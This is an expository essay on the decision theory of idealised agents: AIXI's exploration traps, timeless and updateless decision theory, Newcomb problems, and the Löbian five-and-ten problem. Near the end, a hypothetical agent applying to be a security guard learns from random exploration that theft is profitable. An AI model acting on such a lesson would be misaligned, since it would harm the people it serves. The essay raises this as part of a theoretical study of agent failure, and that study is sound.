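Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with numbers. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on, but the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that this cycle never comes. Each cycle counts for 90% as much as the one before. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875 per cycle on average, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should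 explore. Suppose that it tries again in cycle 100 and receives 0. It now gives a probability of 102/103 to the possibility that the change never comes, and another attempt is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455.$$

That is less than 0.5, so it never tries again. If the change comes in cycle 150, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of its life.

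Several agents avoid this by exploring more than their expected reward justifies. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random, in proportion to its current weight, acts as if it were the true one for a stretch of cycles, and then draws again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends it as a remedy for bad priors. In the greenhouse, where the threat has 99% of the weight, it would take about a hundred draws on average to pick an environment without the threat. BayesExp explores for a stretch whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that shrinks over time. Finding out whether the greenhouse threat is real would provide about 0.08 bits, so BayesExp would eventually test it.

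Both agents have guarantees on the gap in value between their own policy and the best policy from the same point on. For Thompson sampling, the expected gap tends to zero in every environment in the class. For BayesExp, the gap averaged over time tends to zero, provided that the number of cycles the agent looks ahead grows more slowly than its age. A related agent called Inq has the strongest guarantee, known as strong asymptotic optimality. Under standard discounting, its gap tends to zero with probability one. These results hold for any universal machine, so even a dogmatic prior can't paralyse these agents permanently.

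### What traps still cost

The guarantees compare the agent with the best policy available from its current situation. If it is already in hell, every action earns 0, so any action is optimal. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues assume that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards for ever. They prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is then certain either to be destroyed or to reach a point after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent free to act in the real world normally has such opportunities. A slightly weaker version of the result covers agents like BayesExp, whose gap from optimal value vanishes only on average.

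The proof uses the opposite of the dogmatic threat. For any action, some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but will give maximal rewards for ever if the agent tries the action once more. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually do well in every computable environment, so it can't ignore this possibility and tries every action again and again. If one of those actions carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

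Exploration is much less harmful when agents can recover from their mistakes. Leike's thesis shows that if recovery sacrifices less and less reward over time, and the discounting is suitable, Thompson sampling's average loss of reward per cycle tends to zero. Recovery is not guaranteed in the real world, so Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking for help tends to zero. In the greenhouse, a mentor who watered the plants would show Mentee that the threat was empty. But Mentee is not guaranteed to discover anything that its mentor never tries, and a reckless mentor could still destroy it.

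Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk outweighs the benefit. The greenhouse agent goes wrong because it puts 99% of its weight on an arbitrary threat. Forcing every agent to explore for ever would remove useful caution as well.

### Utilities without an upper limit

So far every action has had a definite value, but *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) describes agents whose actions have no usable value. De Blanc replaces AIXI's rewards with an unbounded utility function, which assigns a number to each infinite sequence of percepts. He also assumes that a program can find, for any level of utility, a finite sequence of percepts that guarantees at least that much, and that the prior gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound. The expected utility of every policy is then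 either infinite or undefined.

When utility is unbounded, expected utility can fail to converge because short programs can describe enormous numbers. A program of 100 bits has a weight of about $2^{-100}$, or roughly $10^{-30}$. If it prints percepts worth $10^{100}$ units of utility, it contributes about $10^{70}$ to the expected utility. De Blanc proves that there are infinitely many programs whose utility is at least as large as the inverse of their probability. Each adds at least 1 to the sum, so the sum cannot converge. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is undefined.

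The programs in his proof ignore the agent's actions, but unlike Model 2, they don't cancel out when the agent compares its options. Both options can have infinite value, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Comparing the options program by program doesn't help either, because other programs give vast rewards for one action and none for another, while their counterparts do the reverse. The agent can't conclude that its options are equally good, so a tie-breaking rule doesn't apply.

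AIXI avoids this because its rewards are bounded and it either stops planning at a horizon or discounts later rewards enough to keep their total finite. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of $m$ cycles, no program can give more than $m$ in total. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so the expected total is also at most $m$. Both conditions are needed, because an undiscounted reward of 1 per cycle forever would add up to infinity. Bounded rewards do not protect against a dogmatic prior, because the punishment it leads the agent to expect is a reward of 0.

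## How AIXI differs from timeless decision theory

In a recorded tutorial on AIXI and timeless decision theory (TDT), Christiano presented his argument for existential despair and then asked how a machine should choose if it accepts that physics already determines its output. The machine may even have read its own source code, which has one definite output whether or not the machine has worked it out yet. TDT is Yudkowsky's rule that an agent should choose as if it set the output of the computation it carries out, wherever that computation occurs.

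In Christiano's answer, the machine's output is a mathematical fact, but the machine can only assign probabilities to it until it has finished deciding. It is also uncertain about its utility, and the two uncertainties are connected. For example, it might know that its utility is 0 if its program outputs 0 and 1 if its program outputs 1, but not know which output the program will give. For each possible output, the machine calculates the utility it would expect if it learned that its program gives that output. It then produces the output with the highest expected utility.

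This rule works even for a machine that is certain of Model 2, the program that runs physics and ignores the outputs it receives. Suppose only a lit lamp earns a reward. AIXI writes a 1 or a 0 on Model 2's input tape and gets the same percept back either way. Instead of changing the tape, Christiano's machine reasons that if its program outputs 1, the circuits running it will put a 1 on the wire and the lamp will light, so it outputs 1.

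The silly exceptions also no longer outweigh useful plans. In the earlier example, a useful plan earned 1,000 extra units only under Model 1, whose weight was about $2^{-10{,}000}$. Now the plan earns those units under Model 2, which has nearly all the weight, so its expected gain is far larger than that of a string that yields one unit with weight $2^{-100}$.

Christiano acknowledged that this is close to evidential decision theory (EDT). His machine conditions on the mathematical statement that a particular program gives a particular output, whereas an EDT agent conditions on "I do this", and it can be unclear what "I" refers to. The introduction to the online recording includes a correction that he wrote "UDT" (updateless decision theory) but meant TDT. A commenter replied that the description fits both. Christiano warned that nobody had formalised the idea yet, and he expected trouble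 when somebody tried.

### A node for the computation

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) begins constructing its theory with an example of two pocket calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor but haven't done the multiplication, and a reliable source says the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You give each answer a probability of 50%. The probability that both screens show 669,186 should also be 50%. An ordinary causal diagram makes it 25%, because once you know the physical state of both calculators, nothing else in the diagram connects them.

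Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both screens. The node represents your ignorance of a logical fact, not a physical cause of what the screens show. That ignorance remains even after you know all the relevant physical facts.

TDT represents a decision in the same way. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, Andy is a person who runs on a computer. The experimenters copy him at 7 a.m., watch what the copy chooses, and fill the closed box accordingly. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. A single node $C$ stands for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's own. In the notation used earlier for causal decision theory (CDT), TDT picks

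$$\arg\max_a \sum_o u(o)\,P(o\mid do(C:=a)),$$

where $u(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$. Whatever doesn't depend on $C$ stays fixed, including Andy's state at 7 a.m. and the thousand dollars in the open box. The copy's choice, the contents of the closed box and Andy's own choice all change together.

CDT sets only Andy's act at 8 a.m., so it evaluates a world in which two faithful runs of the same computation give different results. Andy can see that this world is impossible. Under TDT he also has to imagine impossible worlds, because the computation has only one output, but he doesn't yet know which of the worlds he imagines are impossible.

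Wei Dai published UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would write up TDT soon. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm that has to choose an output string $Y$, given its own source code $S$ and a string $X$ of all its memories and sensory data. Dai then asked Yudkowsky why he had never mentioned that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, and Yudkowsky replied with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

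A TDT agent updates its beliefs on its observations before choosing an action, whereas a UDT agent picks the mapping from observations to actions that is best as judged from the prior, and keeps to it. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it pays \$10,000 to any agent that it predicts would hand over \$100 on heads. The coin lands heads and the predictor asks for the \$100. An agent that has updated on heads expects only a loss and refuses. Judged from the prior, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = \$4,950, so a UDT agent pays.

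Yudkowsky and Soares set out TDT's successor, functional decision theory, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent following this theory treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best result.

### The same problems under different rules

Everitt and colleagues work through Newcomb's problem with an agent that initially thinks the closed box equally likely to be full or empty. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, EDT expects \$990,000 from taking one box and \$11,000 from taking both. CDT keeps the probability of a full box at one half whatever the agent does, so it expects \$500,000 from one box and \$501,000 from both. EDT takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the two rules disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

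TDT recommends one-boxing here, as EDT does. To model an imperfect predictor, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. Setting the computation's output to "one box" then makes it 99% likely that the box is full.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 4 and a lone cooperator 0. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $3p$ for cooperating and $1+3p$ for defecting, so CDT defects against anyone, including an exact copy of itself. Against a copy, TDT sets the output of the computation that both players run, so it compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates.

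EDT also cooperates if its beliefs link the two choices. Everitt and colleagues point out that this link is logical and that their causal graphs leave it out. An evidential agent could use a hidden state to represent which program both players run. But if the agent has already read the program, it knows that state, so nothing in the graph connects its choice with its copy's, as in the problem of the two calculators. TDT's extra node still connects them.

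In the smoking lesion problem, the standard case against EDT, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Should someone who enjoys smoking abstain because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion? Because smoking really does cause cancer, Everitt and colleagues prefer a version in which a parasite replaces the lesion and stroking a kitten replaces smoking. Half of all agents have the parasite, and 80% of infected agents stroke the kitten, compared with 20% of healthy ones. Infection lowers utility by 10 units, and stroking the kitten raises it by 1.

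| Options compared | CDT | EDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: one box / both boxes | 500,000 / **501,000** | **990,000** / 11,000 | **990,000** / 11,000 |
| Copy dilemma: cooperate / defect | 1.5 / **2.5** | **3** / 1 | **3** / 1 |
| Kitten: stroke / leave alone | **−4** / −5 | −7 / **−2** | **−4** / −5 |

(The CDT figures for the copy dilemma assume that the copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect.)

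TDT strokes the kitten because the parasite doesn't depend on the output of the agent's computation. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that causes both throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum, where chewing gum protects against the abscesses. The gene may affect which computation a person carries out, but it can't affect what that computation outputs. If the carriers' shared computation output "avoid gum", just as many people would carry the gene, and more of them would die. Dai has described the smoking lesion as a central motivation for UDT. He had thought that EDT would get it right if the agent first conditioned on its own source code. This doesn't quite work, but it helped him find UDT.

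### Choices made one after another

These are single decisions, whereas AIXI plans over many cycles. Everitt and colleagues extend EDT and CDT to sequences of actions and find two natural versions of EDT. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent treats its whole future policy as evidence. CDT has only one version, because intervening on a later action provides no evidence about what came before it.

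The two evidential agents choose differently if they can see a doctor before they might meet the kitten. Treatment removes the parasite but lowers the agent's payoff by 4 units. A healthy agent always meets the kitten, but an infected agent meets it only one time in five. Neither agent would stroke it. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it chooses treatment. The policy-evidential agent takes its own plan not to stroke the kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and declines treatment.

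In another variant, the agent can look into the closed box before choosing. Both evidential agents refuse to look, even though looking is free, because they would take both boxes once they knew the contents. The action-evidential agent doesn't treat looking as evidence about the contents, so it expects \$501,000 from looking and then taking both boxes. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to take both as evidence that the closed box is empty, so it expects only \$11,000. Both agents expect \$990,000 from taking one box without looking, so they prefer that. The causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it takes both boxes anyway.

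Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by whether it collects the most utility. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem and EDT fails it in the kitten problem, so they accept neither as the final theory.

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Many philosophers reject winning as the test. Yudkowsky reports the causal theorists' complaint that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. A superintelligence could also pay a million dollars to anyone who believes the sky is green, and the belief would still be false. When the agent chooses, the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more in either case. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

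Yudkowsky replies that the predictor pays for a choice, however the agent arrives at it, and not for a mistaken belief. He adds that causal agents want to become one-boxers if they can arrange it before the prediction. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the agent may, before the prediction, pay \$300,000 for a contract that fines it \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs and ends up with \$700,000. The evidential agents see no need for the contract and expect \$990,000. In the gum problem, by contrast, a causal agent has no reason to bind itself in advance, so the two problems differ even by its own standards. Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent able to rewrite itself would choose to imitate TDT on a large class of problems.

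A causal theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes. It may pay to become the kind of agent that takes one box, but once the box is sealed, that doesn't make it rational to give up a thousand dollars. The disagreement is clearest if a UDT agent looks inside first. Evaluated from the prior, a policy of taking only the closed box, whatever it contains, is worth \$990,000, against \$11,000 for always taking both. But in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, the UDT agent sees that the box is empty, still takes only that box, and gets nothing.

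Yudkowsky's reply seems convincing for someone designing an agent before the predictor examines it, because a designer chooses a policy and gets its average result. It is much less convincing as advice to a person already looking at an empty box.

### AIXI and the predictor

Everitt and colleagues observe that Newcomb's problem doesn't settle whether a dualist agent should use the evidential or the causal probabilities. AIXI's choice in the problem therefore depends on which of its programs have the most weight.

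Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, quotes Hutter's claim that his agent makes optimal decisions in any environment that comes from a computable distribution. Newcomb's problem can satisfy this condition, since "pay a million for one box and a thousand for both" is a very short program. It also meets the requirement that percepts not depend on later actions, because the agent learns what it has won only after choosing. The predictor fills the box before the agent chooses, but the program doesn't have to reproduce that order of events. It only has to output the right percepts.

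AIXI also considers programs in which the closed box is full or empty regardless of the action. Let $\lambda$ be the share of weight on the program that links the prize to the choice, and suppose the other two programs share the rest. One-boxing gains \$999,000 if the link is real and loses \$1,000 if it isn't. AIXI takes one box when

$$999{,}000\,\lambda > 1{,}000\,(1-\lambda),$$

which means when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1%. That is roughly the weight of a program ten bits longer than its rivals. Even with no experience of the predictor, AIXI might well take one box, but this depends on the universal machine.

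Repetition makes AIXI much more likely to take one box. Suppose it has always taken both boxes and always received \$1,000. That history fits a link between its choice and the box's contents, but it also fits a box that is always empty. With 1,000 rounds left, trying one box risks \$1,000 once and might gain \$999,000 in every remaining round, so it is worthwhile if AIXI gives the link a probability $\lambda$ above about one in a million. If the link exists, AIXI finds the million and keeps taking one box. If the predictor has filled the box in 63 of the last 100 rounds, a causal agent may wrongly expect a 63% chance of a full box when it takes both, and Yudkowsky notes that it would even pay for a side bet on this. AIXI would turn the bet down because it has seen what follows each of its actions.

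If the agent instead sees what is in the boxes before it chooses, the contents are an earlier percept, so no program in AIXI's class can make them depend on the coming action. In a single round, AIXI takes both boxes, as CDT does.

Learning physics can also make the machine act more like a CDT agent. Suppose a computable approximation of AIXI relies on Model 1, which simulates the machine's circuits and overrides only the output wire. The predictor examined those circuits before filling the box. Changing the output in Model 1 changes what the machine takes but not what the predictor saw, so taking both boxes always pays more under Model 1. Experience doesn't correct this, because Model 1 is consistent with the machine taking one box and finding a million. Under Model 1, the circuits were going to produce that choice anyway, and taking both boxes would have paid \$1,001,000. The machine can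 therefore do worse than one that knows nothing about how the predictor works.

### AIXI against its copy

In 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, Yudkowsky announced a challenge that the bounded agent AIXI*tl* would fail. He promised that it would be fair and physically realisable, with success measured only by reward. Shane Legg guessed that it would involve sentences like Gödel's, which a formal system can't prove. Yudkowsky instead argued that AIXI's inability to reflect on itself makes it vulnerable in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where it would defect even against its mirror image because it wouldn't recognise the symmetry.

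AIXI can represent the symmetry through a mirror hypothesis, under which the other player's move always equals AIXI's own. Under the payoffs above, cooperating is better by 2 if this hypothesis is true, and defecting is better by 1 if the opponent moves independently. In a single round, AIXI therefore cooperates only if the mirror hypothesis has more than a third of the weight, compared with the 0.1% needed in Newcomb's problem. Without experience, AIXI has no particular reason to give it that much weight. A TDT agent that knows it faces a copy cooperates the first time, so Yudkowsky's criticism is largely right for a single round.

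The argument that AIXI defects against its copy is weaker over many rounds. Suppose both copies have always defected, and each suspects that its opponent either mirrors its moves or always defects. With 100 rounds left, trying to cooperate once loses 1 point against a defector and gains up to 200 against a mirror, so AIXI tries it if the mirror hypothesis has more than 1/201 of the weight. Because the copies are deterministic and have had matching experiences, they try it in the same round and both receive 3. This calculation leaves out many other hypotheses, such as an opponent who punishes the first unusual move forever, and AIXI's learning guarantees don't cover a world that contains a second AIXI. Still, AIXI's definition doesn't force it to defect against its copy indefinitely.

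AIXI*tl* lacks the time to simulate its copy, but it can run the mirror program, which only has to repeat a move. An approximation that knows physics and relies on Model 1 would defect, since Model 1 changes only one player's wire. However, a program might locate the output wire by searching for voltages that match the machine's past outputs. If it overrode every match, it would set the copy's wire too, and the machine would act much as TDT recommends. It is unclear which version of the program would be shorter.

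One LessWrong reader objected to grading minds on a hand-picked set of games, since other games make the same abilities useless or harmful. Another replied that the prisoner's dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. The objection has some force against Newcomb's superhuman predictor but less against the copy dilemma, because software is easy to copy and, as Everitt and colleagues note, whoever predicts an AI may have its source code.

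### Training AIXI to act like a UDT agent

In a comment on Christiano's original post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that AIXI's hypothesis class might already contain what it needs to act as a UDT agent. He described a program, B, that knows the world's program and the machine's own program. Given a possible output, B assumes as a matter of logic that the machine's program produces it, and works out what the machine would then observe. B's predictions are correct for the output the machine really produces, so experience never rules B out. If B had most of the weight, the machine would act as a UDT agent. Nesov thought trainers might bring this about by rewarding the decisions UDT would make.

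Christiano wrote that such training could perhaps teach the machine to behave like UDT, or like any other algorithm, but he didn't see how it would ever lead the machine to believe B. Nesov replied that training couldn't produce just any algorithm, because the machine always maximises reward. He was claiming only that some state of knowledge would probably make AIXI good at these problems, not that AIXI would reach that state on its own.

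Nesov seems right that such a state could exist, and Christiano seems right that rewards alone don't single it out. Suppose trainers reward the machine a thousand times for taking one box. B predicts the rewards, but so does a program that rewards one-boxing and has nothing to do with logic. The two can make different predictions about the next unfamiliar problem. B also has to contain a method for reasoning about outputs that the machine won't produce, which adds to its length without improving its predictions, a disadvantage it shares with Model 1.

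*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy moved the language model Kimi towards CDT. A simple calculation shows how this could happen in principle. Suppose a learner and its copy each cooperate with probability $p$, but draw their moves separately. Their average reward is $1+2p$, so both do best if they always cooperate. But at every value of $p$, the learner gets 1 more on average when it defects than when it cooperates, so a method that reinforces whichever move got more reward will push $p$ down to 0. AIXI's choices aren't random in this way, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it undermines the idea that playing against copies naturally teaches an agent to think like UDT.

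### What each theory leaves out

AIXI refers to itself only through the maxima in its formula, which assume that it will keep choosing the best action until the horizon. It has no description of the program that chooses its actions, and adding one would be a substantial change. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* notes that if AIXI*tl*'s output channel were connected to its own source code, the result would no longer be AIXI*tl*. In the discussion, a commenter expected such an agent to rewrite itself almost at once into something useless, because it would start without a good model of what its changes do.

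TDT relies on a causal diagram of the agent's situation but doesn't explain how an agent would construct one. AIXI starts with a prior over every computable environment, and there are theorems about how fast it learns. In Yudkowsky's paper, a person draws the diagram, decides which processes run the same computation, and supplies the probabilities of its possible outputs. Yudkowsky leaves open how to calculate those probabilities and suggests asking a human mathematician for the time being. He also calls his treatment of imperfect predictors somewhat ad hoc, since causal networks aren't well suited to uncertainty about mathematics. In 2015, Everitt and colleagues wrote that neither TDT nor UDT had yet been explicitly formalised.

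The hardest part to formalise is the logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation gave a different output. TDT needs one for every option except the one it takes. While the agent is unsure of its output, it can treat the alternatives as possible. But if it can prove that it will take action A, it still has to work out what B would lead to. Setting the node $C$ to B then means assuming something the agent can refute, and an agent that reasons by proof can derive false conclusions about the actions it doesn't take. Demski and Garrabrant list how to handle this case as an open problem, along with how to combine UDT with uncertainty about logic.

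## Agents that prove theorems about their own choices

An agent using TDT or UDT needs to know what would follow if its program gave a particular output. An obvious way to find out is by proof. The agent has the source code of its own program and of the world, searches for theorems of the form "if my program outputs this, my utility is that", and gives the output with the highest proven utility. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev built models of UDT along these lines, and some of them can fail to choose a ten-dollar bill over a five-dollar bill.

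Demski and Garrabrant present this five-and-ten problem as two short programs. The universe program pays \$5 if the agent outputs 5 and \$10 if it outputs 10. Write $A$ for the agent's output and $U$ for the payment. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of any sentence of the form

$$(A=5\rightarrow U=x)\;\wedge\;(A=10\rightarrow U=y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. (A program can refer to its own source code through a standard trick called quining.)

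The agent should find no such proof, since taking the \$5 pays \$5 and taking the \$10 pays \$10. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the \$5.

### Löb's theorem

A formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, can express statements about its own proofs. Write $\Box P$ for "the system proves $P$". If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true things, then $\Box P\rightarrow P$ is true for every sentence $P$. One might expect the system to be able to prove all of these harmless-looking statements. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it can't:

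> If the system proves $\Box P\rightarrow P$, then it proves $P$.

So the system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" only when it can prove $P$ anyway. The science review Inference explains that Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about a sentence that asserts its own provability. For that sentence, $\Box P\rightarrow P$ holds by construction, so the sentence is provable.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves $\Box P\rightarrow P$, and add "not $P$" as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can prove that the original one doesn't prove $P$. If the original system doesn't prove $P$, adding "not $P$" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system can also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must then be inconsistent. "Not $P$" therefore contradicts the original axioms,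 so the original system proves $P$.

To show how this can lead an agent to take \$5 instead of \$10, *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the problem to a simpler rule: "If I can prove that I will take \$5, I take \$5." Suppose the agent otherwise takes \$10, and let $P$ be the statement "I take \$5." By reading its own code, the agent can prove that if $P$ is provable, then it takes \$5. This is $\Box P\rightarrow P$, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$, and it therefore takes \$5 regardless of what the bills are worth.

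### Proving that \$10 is worth nothing

In the full problem, let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0":

$$P:\quad (A=5\rightarrow U=5)\;\wedge\;(A=10\rightarrow U=0).$$

The proof of $P$ runs as follows.

1. Suppose that the system proves $P$.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof in which $x$ is larger than $y$, so the agent outputs 5.
3. The universe pays 5 when the agent outputs 5. So $A=5\rightarrow U=5$ is true.
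4. Since the agent outputs 5, "$A=10$" is false. In logic an implication with a false first half is true, so $A=10\rightarrow U=0$ is true.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give $P$. So if the system proves $P$, then $P$ is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 rely only on the source code of the two programs, so the system can carry them out itself. It proves $\Box P\rightarrow P$.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$.
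8. The agent finds this proof and takes the \$5.

Readers still question this argument. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* writes it out in symbols because its author doubted that it was valid. Lines 1 to 5 establish only a conditional, so line 1 can assume the thing to be proved, although this looks suspicious. Löb's theorem then turns that conditional into $P$ itself.

Line 2 also requires the agent to search long enough to find the proof. Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for reasoners with limited memory and time, so an agent can fall into this trap without infinite computing power.

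### Why a true conditional is a bad guide

The agent has made no logical mistake. It can also prove $A=10\rightarrow U=10$ by reading the universe's code, and this doesn't contradict $A=10\rightarrow U=0$. Together the two statements imply that the agent doesn't output 10, which is true. Because the agent doesn't output 10, "If the agent outputs 10, it gets a million dollars" is also true.

Someone choosing between the bills wants to know how the payment depends on the choice. The statement $A=10\rightarrow U=10$ describes this dependence, because it follows from the universe's code and would hold for any agent. But $A=10\rightarrow U=0$ is true only because this agent doesn't take the \$10, and the agent rejects the \$10 only because it found a proof of that statement. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, and add that further learning or thought doesn't remove the error.

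Checking the proof doesn't help either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate module and acts on them only if they are valid. The module looks for a proof that the worse action is best and ignores every other proof. It finds one by the same use of Löb's theorem, and the agent verifies it and takes the worse action. A commenter compared the module's selectiveness to motivated scepticism. Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs threaten UDT.

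A machine in existential despair would see no difference between the two bills, because it relies on Christiano's Model 2, which predicts the same payment whichever output it is given. The agent that searches for proofs, by contrast, thinks its choice matters a great deal. It expects \$5 from one action and nothing from the other, and it is wrong only about the action it will not take.

AIXI would have no trouble here if it knew the rule for the payments. It would write 10 on the input tape of a program that pays whatever it receives, and read off a payment of 10. One of cousin_it's readers proposed a similar approach for the proving agent, which was to hide its source code from it and treat its output as an unknown variable. This works if every copy of that variable is already marked in the problem, including any copy inside a predictor. But TDT and UDT were meant for agents that recognise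 their own computation wherever it occurs, and an agent that can't read its own code has no obvious way to do that.

### Taking any action it rules out

One of Slepnev's remedies adds a step before the agent compares its options. If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. This rule is nicknamed "playing chicken with the universe".

An agent with a sound proof system never has to carry out this threat. If the system proved that the agent won't take the \$10, the agent would take it and the theorem would be false, but a sound system proves no false theorems. This also rules out the spurious proof. If the system proved $A=10\rightarrow U=0$, it could combine this with $A=10\rightarrow U=10$ and infer that the agent doesn't output 10, which a sound system can't prove. The system can prove only the real payments, so the agent takes the \$10. For the same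 reason, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs its program.

The remedy prevents the agent from knowing what it will do. An outsider who assumes that the system is sound can prove that the agent takes the \$10, but the agent can't. It is also unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep a rule that limits its self-knowledge in this way. One version of the remedy gives the agent an oracle that reports whether a sentence has a proof of any length, which no computer can do.

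MIRI's *New report* (2014) presents Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's result that playing chicken is the only way for certain UDT agents to guarantee optimal behaviour. The result applies to agents that search for proofs in a simple order and know what that order is.

### How long to search, and in what order

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheat slightly in their version of the problem, because the agent takes the \$5 when it finds a suitable proof and the \$10 by default. In a fairer version, the agent would accept any proof of what both actions pay and then take the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it finds a proof of the actual payments early and takes the \$10, because those payments follow almost immediately from the universe's code.

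This success depends on the universe being simple. Suppose the universe program runs a long and complicated calculation before it pays the \$10. The honest proof has to follow that calculation to the end. The spurious proof can skip it, since it relies only on the agent not taking the \$10, so it stays about as short as before and may come first. In another of cousin_it's examples, the long calculation ends in a payment of 0 instead of 10. An agent that finds the spurious proof then correctly takes the \$5, but because of that proof rather than because the other option pays 0.

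A strict limit on proof length would stop the original agent from finding the spurious proof, but it would also stop it from finding useful proofs about any world that takes some effort to predict. Getting rid of Löb's theorem would also have a drawback, because the same reasoning that costs this agent \$5 can help other agents cooperate. Critch used his bounded version of the theorem to show that programs that read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two copies of a program each cooperate if they can prove that their opponent cooperates. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and both receive the reward for mutual cooperation.

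Another option is to stop comparing actions. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a December 2013 workshop note, Fallenstein considers a satisficer, an agent that takes an action once it has proved that the action reaches some fixed level of utility. Suppose the level is 7. If the agent took the \$5 because it had proved that this yields at least 7, the proof would be about an action it actually took, so the conclusion would be false. A sound system can't prove that, so the agent takes the \$10. But if the level were 5, it might take the \$5 instead.

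Fallenstein also shows that reintroducing even a limited comparison between actions brings the problem back. Suppose an agent takes the \$10 unless it can prove that the \$5 pays more. This rule looks more realistic than requiring a proof that some action is best, but the agent again has to reason about an action it may not take. It can prove that taking the \$10 pays 1 and so take the \$5, which makes the statement about the \$10 true.

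### Trying actions at random

An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. To find the expected payment from taking the \$10, it divides, for each possible payment, the probability of taking the \$10 and getting that payment by the probability of taking the \$10. If it is certain that it will take the \$5, it divides 0 by 0, so the expected payment is undefined.

A little doubt makes the division possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. So it expects the right path to turn out badly and takes the left one.

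Epsilon-exploration forces the agent to take each action with at least some small probability. An agent that meets the two bills many times and picks at random in 1% of the rounds will take the wrong bill in 0.5% of them, losing an average of 2.5 cents per round, but it will learn from experience what each bill pays. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. One way to ensure this is to make the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of its next one.

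Exploration can mislead an agent even when no action is fatal, because taking an action at random can have different consequences from taking it habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. But an agent whose code made it steal regularly would never get the job.

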